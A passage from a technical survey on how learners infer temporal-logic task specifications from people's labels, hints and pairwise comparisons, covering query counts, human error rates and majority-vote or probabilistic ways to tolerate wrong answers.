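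Many more formulas are equivalent in environments than on free traces. A learner that compared all rivals dropped about 300 equivalent formulas per run in environments, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. In Office world, for example, no feasible run begins in a labelled place, so all formulas that require a run to begin in one are equivalent, because they reject every feasible run. Ten short random walks may well include no completed errand. The learner's hypothesis could then be a formula that no feasible run satisfies, and the next three rivals could also be such formulas. With smallest-first order, only 5 of the 35 Office world runs found the target.

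Roy and Huang then checked whether random tests would expose the wrong formulas. They drew new traces at random and compared the teacher's label for each with the formula's. On free traces, 30 tests caught 38 of the 44 failures, and 60 tests caught them all. In environments, 60 tests caught 3 of 135 failures, and 300 tests caught 21: all 15 in DoorKey, 6 of 105 in Office world and none of 15 in Taxi.

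The incorrect formulas that went undetected were wrong on at most 0.2% of a sample of 20,000 random runs. But a robot doing its task doesn't move at random, and it may often produce runs that random walks almost never reach. Sampling gives a guarantee only about the kind of run it samples. It was also an inefficient way to find mistakes here, because comparing every rival formula would have prevented all 135 failures with an average of 1.8 to 3.8 extra labels, depending on the order.

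Comparing every rival formula is difficult because it takes so much computation. With a size limit of nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The version that uses a logic solver needs much less memory, but only two of its 16 runs with size limits of nine and ten finished within ten minutes. All 16 reached a formula equivalent to the target, but establishing that nothing else fitted was harder, because the solver spent the remaining time excluding alternative encodings of formulas it had already considered.

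### Hints in ordinary language

A label shows whether a run is acceptable but not why. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner ask about the kind of problem: whether something happens that shouldn't, whether something required is missing, whether events happen in the wrong order, whether a task is left unfinished, and whether anything happens too often or not often enough. A "yes" points to a family of common formulas. The learner can use this family to *rank* the candidate formulas and consider the likely ones first, or to *restrict* its search to the family until no formula in it fits the labels.

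The simulated teacher worked out its hints from the target formula. The kinds of problem on offer matched 10 of the 20 free-trace targets and 14 of the 16 environment targets, and for the others the teacher answered "unsure". Roy and Huang also tested deliberately wrong hints. These are the results when the learner compared all rivals:

| Hint about the kind of problem | Labels, free traces | Targets found | Labels, environments | Targets found |
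|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 12.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, for ranking | 16.0 | 100 of 100 | 12.4 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, for restricting | 14.6 | 100 of 100 | 10.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, for ranking | 15.7 | 100 of 100 | 12.6 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, for restricting | 13.7 | 74 of 100 | 8.8 | 43 of 80 |

Ranking hardly affected the number of labels. Wrong hints did slightly better than correct ones on free traces, so differences of this size probably mean little. Ranking helped more with the three-rival shortcut, where correct hints raised the number of targets found in environments from 40 to 64.

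Restricting the search saved 1.6 labels on free traces and 2 in environments, not counting the effort of giving the hint. There are five kinds of problem, so the person might answer up to five extra questions to save two labels. The hint would be worthwhile if those questions were much easier than judging a trace, but Roy and Huang did not measure this.

A more specific hint is a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". The learner then prioritizes formulas that reject every short trace the requirement rejects. For the targets that could receive such a hint, the average fell from 16.0 to 14.1 labels on free traces and from 13.7 to 11.9 in environments. Adding the general hint saved almost no more labels. In practice, a program would have to translate the person's sentence into a formula, possibly with a large language model. Roy and Huang assumed a correct translation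 was already available.

A wrong restriction can make the learner return a wrong formula, because the learner abandons the restriction only when no formula inside it fits. With wrong specific hints, the learner found the target in only 58 of 100 free-trace runs. Some of those failures wouldn't matter to a person. In one, the learner returned "eventually always a" instead of "always eventually a", which differ only on the empty trace. Still, a learner that isn't sure of a hint should use it only for ranking, which never excludes the target.

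### Earlier counts from simulated teachers

When Camacho and McIlraith tested their learner, a program answered its equivalence queries and computed the counterexamples. The learner needed between 5 and 11 counterexamples for six formulas with one or two operators. Identifying the smallest automaton for each formula would take between 22 and 42 labelled traces, so restricting the search to formulas and preferring small ones considerably reduced the number of labels needed.

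They prove that the number of questions is at most exponential in the size of the formula, but in tests with formulas of up to size 11 it grew roughly in proportion to size. Roy and Huang's counts rise similarly, by about two labels per unit of size. If each answer removed a constant fraction of the candidates, the number of questions would grow with the logarithm of the number of formulas. That logarithm grows linearly with size because the number of formulas grows exponentially.

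*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) reported an average of 2.4 questions. Its tool, LtlTalk, starts from a sentence and one demonstration. In the paper's main example, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers a simulated robot to that square to pick one up. The tool generates a few formulas that fit, such as "pick one red item", "pick one item of any colour" and "pick every red item". It then shows the robot picking a green item, which the user rejects, and then picking only one of two red items, which the user accepts. These two answers leave one of four candidates, as in the courier example.

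The demonstration supplies much more than one label. LtlTalk assumes that people don't do more than necessary, so if the robot completes the task in ten steps, the tool labels each of the nine shorter beginnings of that run as unacceptable. It similarly assumes that people don't pick up more items than the task requires. It then ranks formulas by how well their terms match the user's sentence and keeps the best five.

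Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks of their own, running each five times. The target was among the five candidates in 38 of the 50 runs, and LtlTalk ended with it in all 38. Before asking questions, it had ranked the target first in only 15 runs, so the questions helped, but they could not recover a target that was missing from the list. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit. On these tasks, LtlTalk still asked between two and three questions on average and finished with a wrong formula. The low number of questions therefore reflects a short list of candidates, which may omit the target.

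LtlTalk's success depended largely on the sentence and the assumption about shorter beginnings. Without the sentence, it found the target in 9 of 50 runs. Without the negative examples from shorter beginnings, it found the target in 16, although it asked slightly more questions, 2.7 on average. The evaluation had no human participants, so it doesn't test whether people demonstrate tasks without unnecessary steps.

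*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Linard and Tůmová, 2020) describes a learner that infers a rule in signal temporal logic by querying an unknown system, so a machine rather than a person gives the answers. According to Roy and Huang, the learner builds a decision tree from membership and equivalence queries, and its convergence to the target is supported by experiments, not by a proof. A large number of queries is less of a problem here because a system under test can answer many more than a person would.

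### Labels from people

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), human participants taught a robot arm to set a dinner table with five objects. Each participant gave two demonstrations, then watched the robot set the table three times and said after each attempt whether it was acceptable. The robot then performed the task three more times to show what it had learned.

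The results cover 27 participants. Fifteen took part in the laboratory, where a hardware failure ended the sessions of three others. The remaining 12 took part by video after the pandemic stopped in-person studies, and commanded the robot remotely. Twenty-one participants taught the robot to put all five objects on the table, placing the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The other six taught it to place a plate and bowl, with a knife and fork optional, and never to place the small plate.

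The learner assigns probabilities to formulas that combine simple requirements: never do this, eventually do that, do one thing before another. It asks about the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%. If a restrictive formula and a permissive one both fit the demonstrations, it gives the restrictive one a higher probability. For example, if every demonstration places the plate before the bowl, it favors formulas that require that order. It can test this by placing the bowl without the plate and asking whether that is acceptable.

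All of the robot's final performances were correct, but its most probable formula matched the target for only 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and 2 of the 6 who taught the second. In six more cases, the formula differed from the target by a single requirement. The robot could succeed without the right formula because it planned to satisfy a set of formulas with the highest total probability it could, which often meant following requirements that the person hadn't imposed. For example, a robot that always lays the knife and fork performs the second task correctly even if its formula requires them and the person's doesn't.

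Three labels and two demonstrations were therefore enough for correct behaviour, but often not enough to identify the rule. The task was also small, with only 326 possible runs, including doing nothing, because the robot could place each object only once. Twenty of those runs complete the first task.

Shah and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether labels helped more than extra demonstrations. They tried one to six questions, with 200 random targets for each number. Asking about the run whose label was most uncertain brought the learner's beliefs closer to the target than replacing the questions with the same number of demonstrations, and the advantage grew as the learner received more examples. With demonstrations alone, the learner was often confident in a formula that was too strict, perhaps because the demonstrations repeated one another. In an earlier paper, *Interactive Robot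 Training for Temporal Tasks*, Shah and Shah (2018) reported that a learner given only demonstrations of a table-setting rule needed 30 to rank the true formula in its top five and 71 to rank it first. That table may have been harder to set, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

The 27 participants gave 81 labels in total. In the other experiments described here, programs or automated systems answered the questions. The 81 labels don't fully show how well people can teach their own wishes, because the experimenters told each participant which table setting to teach.

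## Asking people to compare two traces instead of labelling one

A person labelling a trace has to decide where "acceptable" begins. The courier's owner may know that passing two hazards is worse than passing one, but not whether one is too many. A comparison query avoids that decision, but the answer gives information about a yes/no rule only if the person's preferences depend on the rule. Shah and colleagues call a person's preferences *membership-respecting* if the person never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one.

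If the person's preferences are of this kind, preferring trace *y* to trace *x* rules out every candidate that accepts *x* and rejects *y*, and a tie rules out every candidate that accepts only one of them. The assumption doesn't restrict how the person ranks two acceptable traces, or two unacceptable ones.

### When one comparison separates two candidates

Suppose only two of the courier's rules are left: "charge before reaching the goal" (candidate 2) and "reach the goal and never cross a hazard" (candidate 3). Candidate 2 accepts "c, h, g" and rejects "g", while candidate 3 does the opposite. Asking the owner which trace they prefer therefore leaves only one candidate. A comparison can separate any two candidates this way if each accepts a trace that the other rejects and the person can compare those traces.

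Suppose the remaining candidates are "reach the goal" (candidate 1) and "reach the goal and avoid hazards" (candidate 3). Candidate 1 accepts every trace that candidate 3 accepts, so no pair contains one trace that only candidate 1 accepts and another that only candidate 3 accepts. The learner could show "g", which reaches the goal directly, and "h, g", which enters a hazard first. An owner who forbids hazards would prefer "g", but an owner who only wants the goal reached might also prefer it because it is shorter, so that answer rules out neither candidate. A preference for "h, g", or a tie, would rule out candidate 3, but the learner can't count on getting either. A single label for "h, g" would distinguish the two, because only candidate 1 accepts that trace.

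Nested candidates like these are common, because adding a requirement to a rule can only reduce the set of traces it accepts. Shah and colleagues also point out that every preference order is consistent with the rule that accepts every trace and the rule that accepts none. If the class contains both, no number of strict preferences can exclude them, so the learner also needs labels.

A learner gets at least as much information about the rule from labels for two traces as from a comparison of them. Any candidate rule that agrees with both labels classifies the two traces as the target rule does, so no comparison answer that respects membership can rule it out. A learner that is guaranteed to identify the rule with *q* comparisons could therefore do so with at most 2*q* labels. Comparisons are worthwhile only if people find comparing two traces easier than labelling both, or make fewer mistakes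 doing it.

### Known and unknown orders

Comparisons are most useful when the learner can already predict their results. Suppose it can rank 1,000 runs from best to worst, perhaps because the person always prefers a shorter route. The acceptable runs are those above some cutoff, which has 1,001 possible positions. Binary search can find that cutoff with ten labels, as it did with the courier's deadline.

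If the learner has to discover the order by asking, sorting 1,000 runs takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. The learner can find the acceptable runs without the complete order, but a chain of comparisons must connect every unlabelled run to a labelled one. Otherwise, some group of runs would be compared only with each other, and they could all be acceptable or all be unacceptable. With ten labels, the learner therefore needs at least 990 comparisons, which brings the total to at least 1,000 questions, as many as it would need to label every run.

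This argument assumes that the person might accept any subset of the runs. A more structured class can require far fewer questions. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) studies half-spaces, rules that accept an example if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The learner may ask which of two examples lies further from the boundary. If no example lies too close to the boundary, or if each can be described in a limited number of bits, about log *n* questions can reveal the labels of *n* examples. Without such conditions, the worst case again requires on the order of *n* questions. The reduction depends on the person's preferences following the same weighted sum as the rule, and an automaton that only accepts or rejects has no such score.

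### Choosing between a label and a comparison

Shah and colleagues' learner gives labels a cost *a* and comparisons a cost *b*, and tries to keep the total cost low. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks two candidates that fit all the answers so far, and up to four traces that distinguish them.
2. From these traces, it chooses the most useful one to label and the most useful pair to compare, judging each question by its least helpful answer.
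3. It estimates a loss for both questions: the cost of the question, divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, times the fraction of candidates that would remain.
4. It chooses between the two questions at random, with better odds for the one with the lower loss.

Two "experts" supply the odds. The pessimistic expert uses the worst possible answer other than "cannot be compared". The historical expert uses the average loss from earlier questions of the same type, which should steer the learner back to labels if the person can't compare most pairs. A bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is unknown, gradually gives more weight to the expert whose advice has worked better.

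The loss formula can favour a useless comparison over an informative label. If the formula weights a label four times as heavily as a comparison, a label that halves the candidates has a loss of 0.5, while a comparison that rules out nothing has a loss of only 0.25. The learner will tend to choose the comparison. Because the choice is random, it still requests labels from time to time, and Shah and colleagues prove that it eventually identifies any target in its class, though it may request many comparisons first.

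The learner can also repair some contradictions. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefer a trace they have labelled unacceptable to one they have labelled acceptable. For automata, the learner translates the answers into a logic problem, and a solver finds a set of answers that cannot all be true. The learner then drops these answers or asks the person to correct them. Dropping the whole set discards correct answers too. In a simulation with deliberate errors, the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose. It can't detect a mistake that is consistent with the person's other answers.

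### The price of a saved label

In the main experiment, a robot already knows that it must avoid lava and reach a charging tile. It has to learn that if it gets wet, it must visit a dryer before it charges. A program answered the questions. Its preferences between traces were random, except that it never preferred a trace that broke the specification to one that satisfied it, and it treated about one pair in ten as incomparable. Shah and colleagues fixed the penalty for asking for a comparison at 1 and raised the penalty for asking for a label. Each time the label penalty doubled, the learner asked for an average of 2.03 more comparisons for every label it avoided.

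A variant of L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the same task. Shah and colleagues' learner also needed two equivalence queries. It needed fewer than 11 labels when one label was weighted the same as four comparisons, but it asked more questions in total.

They also tested the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata over two letters. From their counts, we can work out whether comparisons reduced the total number of questions. The table shows two of the languages and gives, in brackets, the number of questions needed with labels alone. It leaves out equivalence queries, whose number was the same with and without comparisons.

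| Cost of a label | Language 5: labels + comparisons | Total cost | Language 4: labels + comparisons | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 + 5.1 | 13.5 (11.4) | 12.5 + 10.5 | 23.0 (16.6) |
| 2 | 6.6 + 7.0 | 20.2 (22.8) | 11.2 + 25.1 | 47.5 (33.2) |
| 4 | 5.6 + 8.1 | 30.5 (45.6) | 11.4 + 41.3 | 86.9 (66.4) |
| 8 | 4.2 + 9.1 | 42.7 (91.2) | 6.8 + 84.3 | 138.7 (132.8) |

Comparisons lowered the total for none of the seven languages when a label and a comparison counted equally, two when a label counted twice as much, four at four times and five at eight times. Language 5 was one of the two that benefited when a label counted twice as much. For language 4, which forbids more than two zeros in a row, comparisons raised the total at every ratio. These results come from preferences that Shah and colleagues designed to be informative. For example, between two unacceptable traces, the simulated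 person preferred the one that took longer to reach a point where it could no longer become acceptable.

Saving a label takes more comparisons in larger versions of language 4. With six states, raising the penalty for each label from one to eight reduced the labels from 32.4 to 23.6 but increased the comparisons from 34.6 to 218.6, about 21 extra comparisons for each label saved.

The second domain in the main experiments was *monotone predicates*, rules with adjustable limits where loosening a limit can only make more behaviour acceptable. Shah and colleagues' example is a self-driving car that learns how long a journey its user will tolerate and how close it may come to other cars. One candidate rule might allow up to 10 minutes and require at least 2 metres, while another allows up to 20 minutes and requires at least 4 metres. The learner can separate them by asking the user to compare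 an 8-minute trip that keeps 3 metres away with a 15-minute trip that keeps 5 metres away, because the first candidate accepts only the shorter trip and the second only the longer one. If the candidates differ in only one limit, they are nested, meaning one accepts everything the other does, and a comparison may again be useless.

Across 100 random rules of this kind, doubling the penalty for requesting a label led the learner to ask for about 2.4 extra comparisons per label saved. When the penalty was low, introducing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the learner's greedy choices and partly to settings they had tuned for high penalties.

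### Learning an automaton exactly

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that replaces the labels in L* with comparisons. REMAP assumes that every trace has an output from an ordered list, such as "fatal, dangerous, risky, safe". It also assumes that the person always prefers the trace with the higher output, and calls two traces equally good if their outputs are the same. This is a stronger assumption than Shah and colleagues' learner needs. For a yes/no rule, it means that all acceptable traces must tie. An owner who would accept two routes but prefers the shorter one violates it.

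REMAP fills its table with variables where L* would put answers. For the courier's rule "reach the goal and never cross a hazard", the first four traces are the empty trace, "c", "g" and "h", and each gets its own variable. The owner prefers "g" to the other three and calls those three equally good. REMAP merges the three variables into one, which leaves two variables, with the one for "g" greater than the other. It can then match rows and build states as L* does, even though the variables' values are still unknown.

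Before proposing an automaton, REMAP uses a constraint solver to assign each variable an output that fits the comparisons. This example has only two outputs, so "g" must be acceptable and the others unacceptable. If the proposal is wrong, the person supplies a counterexample and its correct output, which is in effect a label. Each counterexample leads to a new state or fixes the value of another variable, so REMAP needs at most *n* + *r* − 1 equivalence queries for *n* states and *r* possible outputs.

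REMAP uses the comparisons to sort the traces in its table. Hsiung and colleagues prove a bound of the order *mn*² ln(*mn*²) on the number of comparisons, for counterexamples of length up to *m* and fixed numbers of letters and outputs. On 14 simulated tasks in two grid worlds, REMAP used about 0.2114 × *N* ln *N* comparisons for a table of *N* traces, while a learner based on L* would use *N* labels. The formula gives about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 traces and 19,500 for 10,000.

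For a yes/no rule, the learner could skip sorting and ask the person to compare every other trace with the same reference trace, which takes *N* − 1 comparisons. If the reference trace is acceptable, "equally good" means yes and "worse" means no, so the person would in effect be labelling each trace while looking at an acceptable example.

When all acceptable runs tie, a comparison can also be more informative than a label, because it has three possible answers. For the courier's four rules, the learner can first ask the owner to compare "g" with "c, h, g". If the owner prefers either one, the learner knows the rule. A tie leaves candidates 1 and 4, which the learner can tell apart by asking about "g" and "c, g". If the four rules are equally likely, this takes 1.5 comparisons on average instead of two labels, although the owner has to look at more traces.

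REMAP still depends on equivalence queries, which people find difficult. Hsiung and colleagues offer a version that tests each proposal on random traces instead. To be 95% sure that the error rate on these traces is at most 1%, the teacher must check 369 traces for the first proposal and more for each later one. For a yes/no rule with ten states, the total could reach about 7,900. A human teacher would check each trace by labelling it, so this version could still require thousands of labels.

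Someone who cares which acceptable run they get may want the agent to learn how they rank runs. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the example of a bee robot pollinating a garden. Its supervisor most wants it to start with tulips and then visit another kind of flower, and regards some other outcomes as incomparable. Their algorithm learns an automaton that ranks traces, and treats "cannot be compared" as information about the ranking. It works from a given set of comparisons and doesn't choose its own questions. If the set is rich enough, the algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton, but deciding whether any automaton of a given size fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete.

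### Whether people compare more reliably than they label

Shah and colleagues justify comparisons by claiming that people are relatively bad at answering membership queries and make fewer mistakes when they compare. Going by their titles, the three studies they cite are about other kinds of judgment. One, from developmental research, improves on Likert ratings (graded scales) by having people pick the best and worst of several items. Another compares pairwise comparisons with Likert ratings of biomedical images. The third is about learning what people want from a machine, but it combines preferences with demonstrations.

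Other papers make a similar leap. Hsiung and colleagues say that people are better at comparing than at giving specific numerical values, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as generally easier than ratings and less biased. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) more cautiously says that researchers use comparisons widely because "it is assumed" that people find them easier. Giving a score out of ten is also a different task from giving a yes/no label, since people may disagree about what a seven means even when they agree about what is acceptable.

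Recent evidence favours comparisons over scores for work whose quality is hard to define. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order much better than their scores on detailed checklists, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the scores, and took less than half the time. Single comparisons were much less dependable than the combined result, matching the intended order only 67% of the time, against 54% for the scores. A learner that removes candidates after every answer would rely on these less dependable single comparisons.

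Studies of pictures are less consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts agreed with each other more when comparing paintings than when scoring them, in nearly every category. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons of abstract art took 14 seconds and direct ratings took 25, but some of its five raters agreed with the others more when rating. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed more when comparing but were not significantly faster.

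The closest evidence on traces favours judging one at a time over comparing two. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate single trajectories of a simulated agent. Their method allows as few as two grades, "good" and "bad", which is almost the same as labelling a trace. People found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. White and colleagues also note that people may compare similar trajectories more slowly and less accurately. That could be a problem for specification learning, where the useful questions are often about pairs that differ by a single event.

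In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis compared videos of a kitchen robot. They completed about 41 of 153 comparisons in the half hour allowed, or one every 44 seconds. A questionnaire about the same preferences took just over four minutes. This doesn't show that labelling would have been quicker, because the questionnaire asked for settings such as speed rather than labels, and a learner that chose its questions would not need all 153 comparisons. None of these studies measures how often people make mistakes both when labelling traces and when comparing the same ones.

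### Where comparisons save effort

At the ratio of comparisons to labels in the robot experiment, comparisons reduce the total effort only if each one takes less than half as much effort as a label. But a comparison usually requires the person to watch two runs instead of one. If most of the work is watching, a comparison takes about as much effort as two labels and gives the learner no more information than those labels would. Comparisons can therefore save effort only when most of the work is deciding and a relative judgment is much easier, or when the person has already seen one of the runs.

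Comparing may be easier in the self-driving car example, since a passenger can often tell which of two trips felt safer without knowing the smallest distance they would accept. But for "never enter the loading bay", the person can label a run as soon as the robot enters. A comparison would give them a second run to watch. It also might not reveal whether they care about the bay, because every run allowed by the rule with the prohibition is also allowed by the rule without it.

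## Wrong answers and "don't know": what they add to the count

Almost all the counts so far assume that the person answers every question correctly, but people sometimes misjudge traces or don't know the answer. The number of extra questions needed depends mainly on whether the person repeats a mistake when the learner asks again.

### How often people misjudge a trace

The best figures come from *Little Tricky Logic*, where one task was to decide whether a trace satisfies a printed formula. Greenman and colleagues collected 728 such answers and attributed 82 of them, or 11%, to specific misconceptions. The share was 12% for a class of 57 students, 14% for 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud, and 3% for 29 researchers. Nearly half of the 82 came from the mistaken belief that "p until q" is true if p holds forever and q never happens.

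Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran similar tests with five groups, described in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three groups worked with LTLf, the finite-trace version of the logic, and the other two, both made up of novices, worked with the infinite-trace version.

| Group | Wrong when judging a trace | Wrong when explaining a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
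|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students taught LTLf (2023) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students taught LTLf (2024) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 novices who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 novices from the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups didn't all answer the same questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But within every group, judging a trace was much easier than explaining or writing a formula.

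Some of these mistakes, such as the ones about "until", come from misreading the formula, which can't happen in a membership query. But a person judging a trace against their own wishes can still overlook an event, forget one of their requirements, or not have decided what they want. The error rate for membership queries could therefore be lower or higher than these percentages. How the learner displays a trace also matters. Greenman and colleagues first printed traces as rows of letters, but switched to pictures after the notation visibly confused 13 respondents.

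The table-setting experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to the real task, but it collected only three labels from each person, so it gives little evidence of how often people make mistakes.

Judging whole rules is harder. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, followed up the capture-the-flag study in which Siu and colleagues measured 45% accuracy. They gave each of 55 people ten rules and asked whether each rule guaranteed that a simulated robot would win. Two groups had to draw runs before answering. To say yes, they had to draw three runs that obeyed the rule and won, and to say no, one that obeyed the rule and lost. Accuracy was 66% for the group that drew runs without feedback, 67% for the group whose runs a program checked, and 62% for a control group that drew nothing. The differences were not significant, but drawing nearly doubled the time people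 spent.

Without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when the rule allowed a loss, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it, presumably because they had found three winning runs and never come across a losing one. Someone can therefore handle single traces well and still answer an equivalence query wrongly.

### One wrong label

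Most of the learners described so far delete every candidate that an answer contradicts, so a single wrong answer deletes the target, and no later answer can bring it back. Suppose the courier's owner wants the robot to reach the goal and never cross a hazard (candidate 3). The owner correctly accepts "g" but overlooks the hazard in "c, h, g" and accepts that too. Only candidate 1 fits both answers, so the learner stops with a specification that lets the robot cross hazards.

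The learner cannot detect the mistake from the answers, because each of the four possible pairs of answers fits one candidate. The same is true of any learner that identifies one of 2^q candidates with *q* questions, since every possible series of answers leads to a candidate. A learner that asks redundant questions may instead find that no candidate fits the answers, which is one way the basic algorithm of Shah and colleagues can end.

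Even when the error rate is low, the chance of at least one wrong label grows with the number of labels. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 labels. If each label has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all 16 are right 72% of the time. At 5% this falls to 44%, and at 10% to 19%.

L* builds the mistake into its machine because it has no list of candidates to delete from. Suppose the owner, with the same rule in mind, wrongly rejects "g, c". In the learner's machine, charging after arrival then leads back to Travelling. In an equivalence query, the owner might object that "g, g, c" should be acceptable. The answers now make c harmful after "g" but harmless after "g, g", so L* adds a state that the real rule doesn't need.

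### Asking again and taking the majority

If errors are independent, each showing of a trace gets a fresh answer. The learner can then ask about the same trace *r* times and go with the majority. Let η be the probability that any one answer is wrong, and suppose it is below 1/2. The majority can be wrong only if at least half of the answers are wrong, although the expected fraction is just η. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability, limits how often this happens. The average of *r* independent yes/no outcomes exceeds its expected value by *t* or more with probability at most exp(−2*rt*²). Here *t* is 1/2 − η, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most δ if

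*r* ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²).

For η = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.18, or 26 answers. If the learner has 20 questions and wants a 99% chance that every majority answer is right, it can split the 1% risk equally among them, which makes δ 0.0005 for each question. Each question then takes 43 answers, for a total of 860.

Hoeffding's bound is convenient but loose. Adding up the exact probabilities shows that 13 answers are enough for the single question, and 25 each for the 20 questions. The learner needs even fewer on average if it stops repeating a question once one answer is far enough ahead. With η = 0.2, the chance that the wrong answer gets six ahead first is 1 in 4,097. The correct answer's lead grows by 0.6 per showing on average, so it takes about ten showings to reach six, or about 200 answers for the 20 questions.

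| Error rate | Answers for one question (Hoeffding, 99%) | Answers per question when 20 must all be right (Hoeffding) | The same, stopping at a safe lead (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 17 | 2 |
| 10% | 15 | 24 | 5 |
| 20% | 26 | 43 | 10 |
| 35% | 103 | 169 | 43 |

The number of questions needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%, where an answer is no better than a coin toss. The error rate in the last row matches the average for Hurley and colleagues' participants on whole rules.

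### Keeping every candidate

Repeating questions wastes effort because the learner settles each one separately before moving on. It can ask fewer questions by giving every candidate a probability and never deleting any. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 1 − η, multiplies the others by η, and rescales them all to sum to 1.

Here is the courier example again, with η = 0.2, candidate 3 as the target, and the same mistake about "c, h, g":

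| Answer | 1. Reach g | 2. Charge first | 3. Never h | 4. Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "g": yes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "c, h, g": yes (wrong) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| "h, g": no | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| "c, h, g": no | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

After the wrong answer, candidate 1 is four times as likely as the target. After two correct answers, the target is four times as likely as any other candidate, and further questions can raise its probability as high as required.

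Suppose there are a million equally likely candidates and the learner can always find a trace that splits the probability in half. A correct answer then multiplies the target's probability by 1.6, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4. If one answer in five is wrong, five answers typically multiply it by about 2.6, so it takes about 72 answers to raise the target from one in a million to a leading position, and a few more to be confident. By comparison, settling 20 questions separately took 200 answers with the better stopping rule and 860 with the simple one.

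The method depends on a reasonable estimate of the error rate η. If the real rate is 20% and the learner assumes 2%, it changes the odds by a factor of 49 after each answer instead of 4, and may soon be almost certain of a wrong rule. The method also has to keep track of every candidate, which is impractical for large classes without approximation. And it can't make up for a lack of traces that split the candidates evenly.

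Sometimes a learner can assume a limit on the number of mistakes instead of a rate. If at most one answer in the whole session is wrong, the learner keeps each candidate until two answers contradict it. The counting argument for the floor still applies, but each candidate now needs *q* + 1 different series of answers, one without a mistake and one for each of the *q* places where the mistake could occur. So *N* × (*q* + 1) can be at most 2^q. For a million candidates, this raises the floor from 20 questions to 25. Allowing two mistakes raises it to 29.

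### When asking again returns the same mistake

A person's 43 answers about the same trace would not be independent, because people remember what they said and may overlook the same thing again. Greenman and colleagues make a related distinction between mistakes, which can come from tiredness or a slip of the hand, and misconceptions, in which the person has the wrong idea. Repeating the question corrects slips but does not correct misconceptions.

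Suppose, then, that the person's answer to each trace is wrong with probability η but stays the same each time the trace is shown. Asking about different traces can still help. If two candidates disagree about 43 traces, and mistakes on different traces are independent, labels for those traces are as informative as 43 independent answers to one question. The learner often has many such traces to choose from. For example, "reach the goal" and "reach the goal and never cross a hazard" disagree about "h, g", "c, h, g", "g, h" and many others. The learner can use the same probabilities as before, as long as it counts each trace only once.

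Some candidates disagree on too few traces for more questions to make up for a wrong answer. "Always eventually g" and "eventually always g" disagree only about the empty trace. If the two are equally likely at first and the person's error rate is η, no number of questions can make the learner more than 1 − η sure which one the person means. Choosing the wrong one hardly matters here, but it does in the one-trace family, where each rule accepts only a single trace. With 1,024 routes and an error rate of 20%, the person would wrongly accept about 205 of them. Even if the person labelled every route, the learner couldn't tell which acceptance was correct.

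Mistakes with a common cause are worse. Suppose the owner never notices a hazard that comes straight after a charge, perhaps because of the way the animation shows charging. The labels then fit the rule "never cross a hazard, except straight after charging". If the class contains that rule, the learner will identify it, and more labels of the same kind will only confirm it. No learner can distinguish this owner from one who wants the exception. The correction has to come from another source, such as a different display or a second person who knows the task.

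A preference for simple rules can expose isolated mistakes. In the L* example, one wrong label for "g, c" forced the learner to add a state. If a three-state machine fits every label but one, the learner could show the trace with the odd label again in a different form before adding the state. Shah and colleagues take a similar approach to repairing contradictory comparisons. But a real exception looks the same as a mistake until the learner checks, so dropping the odd label automatically could remove a requirement the person cares about.

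### Letting people say "don't know"

Some wrong answers are guesses, which the learner can avoid by accepting "don't know" as an answer. Suppose the owner is unsure about 40% of traces and always right about the rest. If the learner insists on a yes or a no, half of the guesses will be wrong, for an error rate of 20%. With a million candidates and even splits, the learner again needs about 72 answers. If the owner can say "don't know", about 33 questions are enough, because 60% of them get a reliable answer that halves the candidates.

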